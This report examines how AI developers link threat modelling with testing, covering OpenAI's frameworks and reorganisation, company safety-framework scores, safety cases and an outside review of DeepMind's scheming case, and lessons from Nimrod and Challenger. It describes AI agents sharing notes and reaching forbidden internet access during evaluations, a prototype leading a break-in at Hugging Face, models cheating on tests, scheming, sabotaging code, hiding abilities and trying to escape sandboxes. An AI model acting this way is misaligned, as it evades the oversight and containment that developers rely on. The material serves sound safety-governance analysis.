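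The benefit of combining hazard analysis and testing is less clear inside Boeing. The company's engineers had made the design change and had access to the original hazard assessment and the simulator data. They had less need for contact with one another than for a rule requiring someone to reconsider the hazard rating before any design change went ahead. Such a rule would also work for separate teams.

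At OpenAI in late May, a team that included both people who watch models in training and people who analyse the test environment's hazards could well have recognized forbidden internet access as a failed control. By 27 June, the responders could already see the alert, its source and the message board. They needed someone who understood what cooperation between agents could lead to, and a clear rule about when to stop.

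OpenAI has since introduced such a rule. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, responders had confirmed that the suspicious activity was real, so the new rule would have called for a pause if OpenAI had placed the alert in the most severe class. The company is also specifying which teams must take part in a response and who may stop or restart a run, and it has begun to require safety cases. Of these changes, only the requirement to include several teams comes close to joining hazard analysis and testing.

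A joined team could also have been more likely to mistake the notes passed between agents for routine cheating. People who test AI models see them cheat all the time, and OpenAI describes cheating as a common problem that it constantly has to fix. An experienced tester might have seen the notes as one more trick to block before the next run. An analyst who hadn't spent years seeing smaller tricks might have been alarmed enough to ask for the evaluation to stop. That analyst would have needed to see the notes in May and to have somebody in charge who would listen.

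## What AI companies publish about who analyses and who tests

AI companies describe parts of how they choose which threats to test, read the results and decide whether to release a model in their safety policies, legal documents and job advertisements. OpenAI has published enough for outsiders to follow most of the process from threat model to release decision. It has published less about how a surprising test result would change a threat model. In the summer of 2026, it reorganized the staff who do this work.

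### Who does what at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on the most severe risks, covers three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, in which a model speeds up AI research. For each category, staff write a threat model, derive capability thresholds from it, and develop or adopt evaluations that indicate when a model may have reached one. In cybersecurity, the "High" threshold is the ability to automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a model that reaches it. The "Critical" threshold is the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, and OpenAI needs safeguards for such a model even during development.

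| Task | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Write and maintain threat models | A threat modeller on the Preparedness team |
| Approve threat models for the tracked categories | The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments |
| Run capability evaluations | Technical staff who work with the threat modeller |
| Recommend safeguards and advise on release | The Safety Advisory Group |
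| Accept or reject the recommendation | OpenAI's leadership |
| Oversee these decisions | The board's Safety and Security Committee |

The undated job advertisement describes the threat modeller's duties. OpenAI wants applicants who know how evaluations work and can connect the results to decisions about safeguards, so it evidently expects threat modellers and evaluators to inform each other's work. But it does not explain whether the threat modeller can insist on a test, or whether an evaluator can insist on a change to a threat model. Colleagues who work well together may not need such rules, but if they disagree a week before a launch, whoever runs the tests will probably get their way.

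OpenAI formally brings hazard analysis and testing together in its Safety Advisory Group. According to OpenAI's *Updating our preparedness framework*, the group reviews a report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then assesses the remaining risk. It also approves the threat models, so it can compare the risks analysts identified with what testers found. However, the group works from written reports, so the testers who felt that a ChatGPT update was slightly "off" could have alerted such a committee only if somebody had written their impression down. OpenAI does not name the group's members in the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them work on threat models or evaluations.

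In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, alongside its own testers. The outside assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This is close to IEEE's integrated arrangement. The assessors could be especially good at finding untested threats if OpenAI let them compare its threat models with its list of tests.

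### From a test result back to the analysis

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The newer framework makes a clear commitment in one direction, from analysis to testing. It says that risk modelling informs how OpenAI evaluates risks before release, and that the company's evaluations test the specific threats its threat modelling has identified.

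OpenAI says that its risk assessments draw on evaluations, monitoring after release and investigations of incidents. For models covered by EU law, it promises to update its published risk report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting a risk no longer hold. Those grounds could include a serious incident or a large change in the model's capabilities. For its most capable models, OpenAI considers every six months whether an update is necessary. It will not consider one necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

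These rules work best for changes that are obviously important. Suppose a tester notices that two agents in separate runs have found a way to share answers. No harm has occurred, and neither agent has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI has to update its report only if somebody concludes that the observation undermines the risk assessment, and the analyst best able to judge that may never hear about it. If a stronger model is due in three weeks, staff could reasonably leave this for the next assessment, but that assessment will cover it only if someone has added it to the threat model.

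When OpenAI accepts a risk, it also records its justification, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might fail. If testers received this list of conditions, they would know which observations to report at once. If a justification assumed that agents cannot communicate between runs, for instance, the tester in the example would see immediately that the shared answers mattered. OpenAI does not say in the framework who receives the list.

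The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal use only when a model might get around human oversight. A research prototype that OpenAI never intends to release may therefore receive less analysis than a product, although the model that led the break-in at Hugging Face was such a prototype.

Sometimes the analysis is adequate but the company misjudges the model. OpenAI warned in its 2025 Preparedness Framework that a model with strong hacking skills might bypass its sandboxes and monitoring. Yet *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, monitoring was not running on the prototype because the company had underestimated the prototype. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory during reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for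 all models at or above the level of its GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost. Staff still have to estimate whether a new model has reached that level, but a mistake now matters less because the level is well below that of the strongest models.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI created the Preparedness team in 2023 to assess catastrophic risks from its models. The team's leadership and duties changed several times. In April 2025, after its second head moved to another job, a company spokesperson said several teams now shared the preparedness work. By the end of the year OpenAI was looking for a new head, and in February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the role.

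The next changes came in July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of the month. The change was part of a wider restructuring (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).

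The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the team's work, divided by subject, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI disputed the report, but the Financial Times did not withdraw it. An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the new head of safety, Saachi Jain.

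In both accounts, different people lead different subjects. The accounts differ on whether a Preparedness team still exists, and outsiders have little evidence to settle the question. The governance framework of May 2026 lists a "Head of Preparedness" among the people who may propose changes to it. The spokesperson did not mention a Head of Preparedness in the August statement, and Scandinaro had moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI. Either the post was vacant or OpenAI had not announced who held it.

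The reorganization's effect on hazard analysis and testing depends less on the label than on what each subject leader controls. If the cyber leader runs both the cyber threat models and the cyber tests, the reorganization may have brought analysts and testers closer together. If the leader runs only the tests, the threat modeller would have to work with three groups instead of one. OpenAI has not said which is the case. A simplified comparison shows how handovers differ between the two ways of dividing the work.

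| Situation | Analysts and testers in separate teams | A joint team for each subject |
|---|---|---|
| A cyber test has a surprising result | Testers have to tell the analysts | The cyber team can deal with it |
| An agent uses hacking skills to escape human control | The analysts can consider the whole scenario | Two subject teams have to confer |
| A danger fits none of the subjects | A general analyst could take it up | No team may feel responsible |

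The Next Web gives arguments for both readings of the change. In a central risk team, staff can file warnings that nobody acts on, because the team is far from the people who build the models. Subject specialists inside the engineering teams can get a problem fixed sooner. But no single team now has the whole picture, and the people who judge the risks may work in the teams that want to ship the product. OpenAI can answer that Jain sees all three subjects, but a manager who receives three reports may not have time to look for dangers that arise only when the subjects overlap.

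The merger of safety and research may have put the staff who assess models under the same senior manager as the staff who build them. If so, the assessors have less managerial independence, however well they cooperate with threat modellers.

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra is some evidence that test results still reach decision-makers. In August, soon after the reported break-up, the company slowed work on Astra because it might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI said it had concluded from further evaluations that Astra did meet the threshold. But this was a favourable case, because cybersecurity had a threat model, a threshold and a set of tests long before Astra existed, and a danger without any of these would be a harder test of the new arrangement.

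### Threats that are hard to measure

OpenAI makes a danger a tracked category only if it meets five criteria. The danger must be plausible, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations of the abilities behind it. Dangers that fail a criterion can become "research categories", for which staff do further threat modelling and develop evaluations.

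The measurability rule makes sense for a policy based on thresholds, because a company cannot act on a threshold unless someone can tell when it has been crossed. But the rule lets the available tests shape the list of threats. It also makes coverage look better than it is, since every tracked threat has a test by definition and serious threats without tests go on a different list.

| Danger | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Subject leader mentioned in August 2026 |
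|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tests, with priority for biology | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tests and risk tiers | Yes |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Part of loss of control | Yes |
| Models undermining their safeguards | Research category | Part of loss of control, with exploratory tiers | No |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | Threat models in development | No |
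| Harmful manipulation | On neither list | Mainly monitoring after release | No |

Each of the three subject leaders covers one of the three tracked categories. The spokesperson may have left other leaders out of a short statement. If there are no others, the dangers with the least developed tests also have no dedicated leader.

Nuclear weapons are one threat that OpenAI names but does not promise to test for before each release. The company reasonably explains that much of the relevant knowledge is secret, so researchers cannot fully study the threat outside a classified setting, and that an attacker would also need nuclear material and special equipment. Some testing may still take place, since OpenAI could ask a model unclassified questions about nuclear physics and a government could run secret tests. But OpenAI's policy does not require a test that could show whether a model has removed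 an important obstacle to building a nuclear weapon. OpenAI says it will keep developing threat models and consult national security officials.

OpenAI's two frameworks also define severe harm differently. The Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework, which is the company's legal document, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A cyberattack that caused $20 billion in damage would count as severe only under the governance framework. Analysts working from the Preparedness Framework could reasonably leave out scenarios that the governance framework requires somebody to assess.

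Touzet and colleagues found that published risk estimates also favour what is easy to measure. Most published scenarios deal with one kind of risk, such as cyberattacks, and do not follow the whole chain of events from the hazard to the harm. A tester who starts from a published scenario might therefore find that it ends before the step that most needs a test.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other developers

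In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared the safety frameworks of 12 companies. The researchers scored each company from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave full marks only for firm, detailed commitments.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Median of 12 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
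| Risk identification | 26% | 22% | 32% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 21% | 28% | 17% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 27% | 38% | 21% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 12% | 35% | 20% |
| Overall | 34% | 20% | 33% | 18% |

No company scored above 10% on either of the two measures that directly concern the link between testing and analysis: a commitment to use red-teaming findings in its risk models, and a process to identify entirely new kinds of risk. On paper, companies therefore made almost no provision for test findings that their risk models did not cover. Microsoft's newer framework is more specific in that it calls for red-teaming to find risks it does not already track.

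Companies did better at explaining how threats lead to tests. Meta had the highest score for risk modelling, 41%. It describes an attack in which an AI system breaks into a well-protected corporate network by itself, and says that the ability to solve complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional would enable it. An evaluator can see from this which ability to measure and why. The choice of ability is questionable, however, because some hacking challenges, like the maze puzzle that Gekker and colleagues mention, have little to do with real attacks.

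Anthropic had the highest governance score of the 12 companies. It was the only one to describe in detail a senior position similar to a chief risk officer, and it scheduled evaluations based on both elapsed time and the amount of computing used in training. For models that needed thorough testing, Anthropic also committed to making a convincing case that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threat models. That would require someone to check the threat models as part of testing. The scores are based on version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced it with version 3 in February 2026, so the scores are not a reliable guide to the rules in force in late 2026.

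Only Google DeepMind's framework covered all four risk areas the researchers looked for, including harmful manipulation. The company also said it would use information from outside its model tests, such as its own progress in speeding up AI research. The framework scored only 12% on governance, which means outsiders could learn little from it about who makes and checks decisions. The researchers also criticized discretionary wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The scores for both Google DeepMind and Anthropic measure commitments, so they cannot show whether the same people write the threat models and run the tests.

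A company's practices can be better or worse than its published policies. For example, its threat modellers may meet the evaluators every morning even if the company has published nothing about it. The researchers note that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of tests, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. They acknowledge that, without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell a company with good practices and brief documents from one that makes detailed promises and breaks them.

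The scores also depend on judgement and on a demanding standard for what companies should publish. The researchers work for SaferAI, which promotes quantitative risk management for AI and helped the company G42 write its framework, which came third. Three of them also co-wrote Touzet's study, so the two studies are not independent evidence that companies neglect risk modelling. Readers can check the scores because the researchers published their reasons and the passages they relied on.

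Even an accurate account of a company's structure would leave out the most useful information, which is how the teams work in practice. A committee that approves every threat model may spend an hour on each or only five minutes. An outsider would need dated records to tell whether handovers work, such as when a tester reported a surprising result, when an analyst read it, and what changed afterwards. None of the frameworks requires a company to publish these records.

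### What the law requires

Companies increasingly write their frameworks to comply with the law. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must give regulators a safety framework, evaluate their models, and carry out risk modelling with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not define these methods and that experts have not agreed on a definition.

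Companies cannot easily fill the gap by copying an existing standard. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), most AI risk management standards predate general-purpose models and cover systems built for narrower tasks.

The Code connects risk modelling with testing in general terms by requiring signatories to consider the information they gather about a risk, including evaluation results, when they model it. It does not require them to match every threat with a test or to record what they did about each unexpected finding. A company could probably comply by giving its analysts a summary of the test results after testing ended, even if that was too late to run new tests.

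California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from their own use of a model. Jackson and colleagues find that the law, like the EU rules, largely leaves the methods to the companies. They also argue that technical questions, such as how to combine different kinds of evidence, cannot be cleanly separated from the question of who builds and checks the risk models. A legislator who wanted to require a link between analysis and testing would therefore have to consider both what the records contain and who is responsible for them.

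SB 53 also gives companies a reason to be vague. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. A company that promised to test every threat it had modelled could be fined for missing one, but it would be much harder to prove that a company had broken a promise to let risk modelling "inform" its evaluations.

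## Safety cases, and what outside reviewers found in them

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In it, a company has to show how its threat models inform its tests, not just promise that they do. The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and engineers now write them for cars, aircraft and tall buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

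### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim, for instance that releasing a model creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The writers then state the context in which the claim holds, such as the model's version, tools and users, and the period covered. They list the hazards, argue that the claim follows if each hazard is under control, and give evidence for every step of the argument.

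In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student in safety assurance, compares part of a safety case's context to a boundary that engineers draw around what they are responsible for. If they draw it too tightly, they never address some risks. Long adds that engineers usually argue about harm from a system's intended use and leave out deliberate attacks. AI threat modellers spend much of their time on attackers, so they know things that writers of conventional safety cases may not.

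The insider in the Pattern Labs scenario is a power company's software developer with no security training. Suppose an AI company wants to release a chatbot that writes code, and claims that the chatbot cannot help such a person succeed.

| Part | In the example | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model does not enable untrained insiders to do serious damage | Whoever decides on the release |
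| Context | One version of the model, which cannot run code itself; networks with ordinary security products; the coming year | Product staff, analysts and testers |
| Hazard list | An insider uses the model to write malicious code | Analysts |
| Argument, step 1 | To do serious damage, an insider has to move through the network undetected | Analysts |
| Argument, step 2 | The model cannot write code that does this in 10% of attempts or more | Testers |
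| Evidence for step 1 | Records of past attacks and the opinions of security experts | Analysts |
| Evidence for step 2 | The model failed in all 29 of its attempts | Testers |

A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has about a 5% chance (0.9²⁹) of failing 29 times in a row, which is where the number 29 comes from. Twenty-nine straight failures are therefore fairly good evidence that the true success rate is below 10%, provided that the attempts were independent and the testers got as much out of the model as an attacker would.

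The argument fails if the threat list is incomplete. Some insiders may already have a password for the system that controls the equipment. They don't need to move through the network, and the model could help them in other ways, such as by explaining how the equipment works. The claim is then false because step 1 is false, even though step 2 is still true and the testers did nothing wrong.

The argument also fails if the test measures something other than the threat. Suppose the analysts were right about step 1, but the testers never showed the model the error messages that its code produced. A real insider would paste them into the chat and ask for a corrected version. The model would then have failed at a harder task than an attacker would set it, so the 29 failures would give little support to step 2.

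The analyst and the tester each have to examine the other's part in some detail. Otherwise the analyst may read only "0 out of 29" and not learn that the error messages were missing, and the tester may miss the problem with step 1 because they never asked who holds which passwords.

Writing out the steps also shows where more work would help. If the company is 80% confident in step 1 and 95% confident in step 2, and the two are independent, it can be 76% confident in the claim. A perfect test would raise this only to 80%, because testing only raises confidence in step 2. Raising confidence in step 1 to 95% would instead raise confidence in the claim to about 90%.

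The more components a safety argument depends on, the more confidence each one needs. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, calculated the confidence needed for part of a published template for cyber safety cases. For 95% confidence in that part, each of its seven components required 99.3% confidence (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the whole part would be about 70%. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the claim needs all of them, so separate lines of argument for the same claim could raise confidence in it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues found such numbers hard to justify, but thought that trying to produce them could improve a safety case.

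Feakins and colleagues found a simpler flaw in the template. It supports the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack directly with evidence, with no argument in between. In the power company example, this would mean going straight from 29 failures to the claim that insiders are harmless, without step 1 for a reader to question.

### The review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. According to DeepMind, a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm this way. DeepMind supported this claim with published research and three threat models, in which a model sabotages code, research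 or the company's decisions. It then used evaluations to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both abilities.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) is a study from SaferAI, Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, and City St George's, University of London. Six people did the review, each spending about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on their draft.

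Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that the reviewers would not influence one another. They then checked its scope and logic, drew a model of the system that DeepMind's staff would use, and worked out for themselves how it could cause severe harm. They looked for counterexamples to DeepMind's assumptions and judged how strongly the evaluations supported its claims. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments against relying on the safety case. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the authors' bias towards finding it safe.

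They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and found gaps in most parts of it.

| Gap | Where it lies |
|---|---|
| No definition of severe harm, and no statement of whether "internal deployment" means DeepMind or all of Google | Claim and context |
| No argument that the three threat models cover every important danger | Threat analysis |
| Little support for the assumption that severe harm requires exceptional stealth | Threat analysis |
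| No link from each evaluation to a safety requirement or a required level of confidence | Between threat analysis and tests |
| Threats from a model with tools and memory, but tests of the model alone | Between threat analysis and tests |
| No proof that the model was not hiding its abilities during the tests | Tests |

A safety requirement would have connected a threat to a test. For the threat of code sabotage, for example, analysts could have required that the model be unable to weaken a monitoring program without a human reviewer noticing. Testers could then have had the model try, and reported how confident they were in the result. DeepMind did connect its threats to its tests through the two abilities, but these are so general that a reader cannot tell which results would indicate a higher risk of code sabotage and which a higher risk of research sabotage.

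The mismatch over tools and memory is more serious. The reviewers' model of the system has 11 components, including a memory, a gateway to other software and the people who approve the model's work. They say DeepMind evaluated only one of the 11, the language model itself. With a memory, a model could learn things about its surroundings that it could not work out alone, and a string of harmless-looking actions could hide an attack that the model lacked the skill to hide in one step. So the model could do badly on both sets of evaluations and still be dangerous in use. The reviewers reached this conclusion by reasoning about the system and did not test the conclusion.

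The reviewers judged that the evaluation results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show exceptional stealth on DeepMind's own tasks. The results only weakly supported the claim the argument depends on, that the model lacks such stealth in real use.

To challenge the assumption about stealth, the reviewers looked for severe harm that nobody had needed to hide. They had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths. One good counterexample is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024. That single change passed the ordinary checks, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. The reviewers also cited the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost over $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after installing faulty code, but that loss is too small to meet their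 definition.

DeepMind's threat models and evaluations appeared in one paper with nine authors, yet there were still gaps between them. Joint authorship evidently does not ensure that every test corresponds to a threat. However, the nine may have divided the analysis and testing among themselves, and DeepMind may have had a hazard log that it did not publish. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research. They held it to the standard for a deployment decision, which would be harsh for a research paper.

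They concluded that their method, Assurance 2.0, had worked well, but Bloomfield is one of its inventors, so that conclusion needs some caution too. They also report that many of the problems were already visible when the six read the safety case separately, especially to those with more experience. A company might therefore get much of the benefit just by asking several experienced people to read a safety case separately before they discuss it.

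The full review took about four months of work for one person, so even six people working full-time would need about three weeks. That is longer than the few days to two weeks developers often spend on bottleneck tests before a release, so outside reviewers would have to start on the threat models well before the test results were ready.

### Evidence from before the argument

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have mostly used safety cases too late. They train a model, test it, and only then explain why it is safe to release. In aviation, engineers trust an aircraft because of decisions they made throughout its development, and test flights supply only part of the evidence. An AI developer could likewise record which dangerous material staff removed from the training data, why they chose one training method over another, and what they did about each hazard in a hazard log.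 The log lists the hazards staff must deal with, and managers can use it to assign each one to somebody.

Testers can collect some evidence only if they plan for it. Suppose analysts worry that a training method rewards deception. If they raise this before training starts, testers can examine copies of the model saved during training to see when deceptive behaviour appears. If the worry comes up only a week before release and nobody has saved copies, testers can examine only the finished model.

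Starting early also makes it harder to fit the argument to the test results. A writer who already knows which tests went well can build the safety case around the threats those tests cover. Barrett, Fox and colleagues say that confidence in a safety case depends partly on how it was built, including what was done to counter bias. They recommend bringing in outsiders whose explicit goal is to find flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

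The case for gathering evidence early rests mainly on experience in other industries, and Feakins and colleagues do not compare AI projects that did so with projects that did not. The top-level claim in their diagram is that an AI system will not lead to catastrophe, but the argument covers only two dangers, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction. They chose these as examples, but a company that used the diagram as a template would need to add many more. Long is doubtful that the methods carry over easily to advanced AI, because engineers who try to apply them run into unsolved scientific questions about how such systems work.

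### When a safety case becomes paperwork

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review (2009), which concluded that escaped fuel had probably reached a hot air duct.

The manufacturer BAE Systems and a project team at the Ministry of Defence drew up the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, when the aircraft had been in service for about 30 years. Haddon-Cave found that many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems handed over its work with about 40% of the hazards still open and 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would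 have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

The Ministry had also hired the defence company QinetiQ as an independent adviser. According to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ supported the work without having read BAE Systems' reports. An adviser who works separately from a safety case's writers may be free of their assumptions, but this helps only if the adviser reads what they wrote.

Haddon-Cave criticized military safety cases in general for being long, obscure and often written by outside consultants with little practical knowledge of the aircraft. The Nimrod safety case fits this description only partly, since BAE Systems was familiar with the aircraft. But its analysts made too little use of the people who flew and maintained it. An AI company could make the same mistake if a policy team wrote the safety case from finished test reports. The policy team might never hear about odd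 results that the testers had treated as scoring errors.

Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having the people who run the system write them, and renaming them "risk cases" to discourage readers from assuming the system is safe. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. They accept the danger of "paper safety", their term for documents that merely rubber-stamp a decision, but blame it on badly done safety cases.

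Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, has argued that safety cases for AI harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer could stop testing after producing one convincing argument. Feakins and colleagues point out that the Ministry of Defence expects safety work to continue until a system goes out of service.

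These replies show that safety cases can be more than paperwork, but not that they usually are. The Ministry of Defence was also the customer for the Nimrod's safety case, and its own project team helped produce it. AI companies work under strong commercial pressure and have no agreed standard for safety cases, so they have at least as much reason to worry about paper safety as the Ministry did.

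### OpenAI's rules for training, staff use and release

OpenAI now wants something like a safety case long before release. In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face incident, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines that call for structured safety documents before staff continue any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI models develop complex new behaviour at each new level of ability.

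The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn describes the procedure in detail (卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*), and IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) gives the same rules on vetoes and accountability.

| Task | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident | Senior leaders in charge of the training run, whose performance reviews take this into account |
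| Look for holes in the safety case and estimate the risk independently | Another team member, who writes a dissent report |
| Respond to the dissent report | The training team |
| Approve or veto the run | Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist |
| Check that the safety case is sound | Internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, and auditors |

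The evidence must cover how staff train the model to behave as intended, contain it and monitor it. Any one of the senior leaders can veto a run, so a research executive who wants to continue cannot overrule a worried head of safety. OpenAI says it is already applying the guidelines and expects to revise them.

The guidelines also cover research prototypes, which OpenAI's earlier framework mostly left out. They provide a way for test findings to feed back into the analysis. If staff discover a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run at once. But staff can apply this rule only if they know what the safety case assumes.

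Neither news report mentions a role for threat modellers. The dissent report may therefore be the first time anyone asks which dangers are missing from the list, and it will be worth little if its writer is afraid to object. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also say that OpenAI had previously encouraged open disagreement. Jasmine Wang had helped to lead the company's safety-case programme. This is the account of people in dispute with the company.

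OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages in a model's life: research, use by OpenAI's staff, and release. The company requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. During research, OpenAI's main concern is containing the model. Once staff use the model, the company also has to know whether it behaves as intended, and after release the company has to deal with misuse by millions of strangers. Because the hazards change at each stage, a test that supported the safety case at one stage may not support it at the next.

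The reviews give analysts and testers fixed dates to compare their work. They could also encourage staff to write a separate safety case for each stage. Feakins and colleagues object to splitting safety cases up, because decisions early in development affect which hazards appear later. Staff could avoid the problem by using one hazard log for all the reviews. If a tester noticed something odd during research, its entry in the log would stay open until somebody explained it, and the reviewers would see the entry before they let the rest of the company use the model.

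## Interviews and fieldwork in security and AI teams

An organization can fail to use what its members know. The day before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built its booster rockets, warned that cold weather could stop the O-rings from working. These rubber seals keep hot gas from escaping between sections of a booster. The engineers advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and Challenger took off at 36°F. It broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

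Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who described structural secrecy, concluded from records in the National Archives that NASA had consistently followed its own decision-making procedure, and that its staff had come to accept a dangerous flaw in the course of that routine work. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, this was a change of mind. When she began her research, the decision to launch Challenger had looked to her like managers breaking rules to keep to a schedule.

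### Two ways to lose a warning

Layers of management and specialist language, like the division of labour, can produce structural secrecy without anyone hiding anything. Vaughan found that even a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident had misunderstood terms that NASA managers used, and so had misunderstood how they made decisions. Deliberate secrecy may have played a part too, since Vaughan (2004) recounts that the commission's investigation indicated that managers had suppressed information about the argument with the engineers.

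Ordinary summarizing could create structural secrecy at an AI company. Suppose testers run an agent 200 times in a sandbox, and everything staff write about the test is true.

| Document | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Tester's notes | The agent looked for a way onto the internet in 40 runs and did not find one |
| Evaluation report | The sandbox held in all 200 runs |
| Summary for the release committee | Containment: passed |
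| Threat model | Assumes that agents do not try to leave a sandbox unless somebody tells them to |

The notes contradict the threat model, but the threat modeller sees only the summary. The tester left out the 40 attempts because the report was about whether the sandbox worked, and the tester could not have known that another team's analysis depended on them.

Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for how people come to treat a departure from the expected as normal. NASA's engineers could not observe the O-rings during a flight, so they examined them afterwards, worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it, for instance by adding heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept coming back, so NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. But a run of safe returns is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. If each of the previous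 24 had carried a 4% risk of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance (0.96²⁴) that all of them returned safely.

The testers in the example might call a meeting the first time an agent looks for a way out of its sandbox. By the tenth time they might file a ticket, and by the fiftieth, filter out the alert. A threat modeller who then read all their notes would find the attempts listed as known behaviour.

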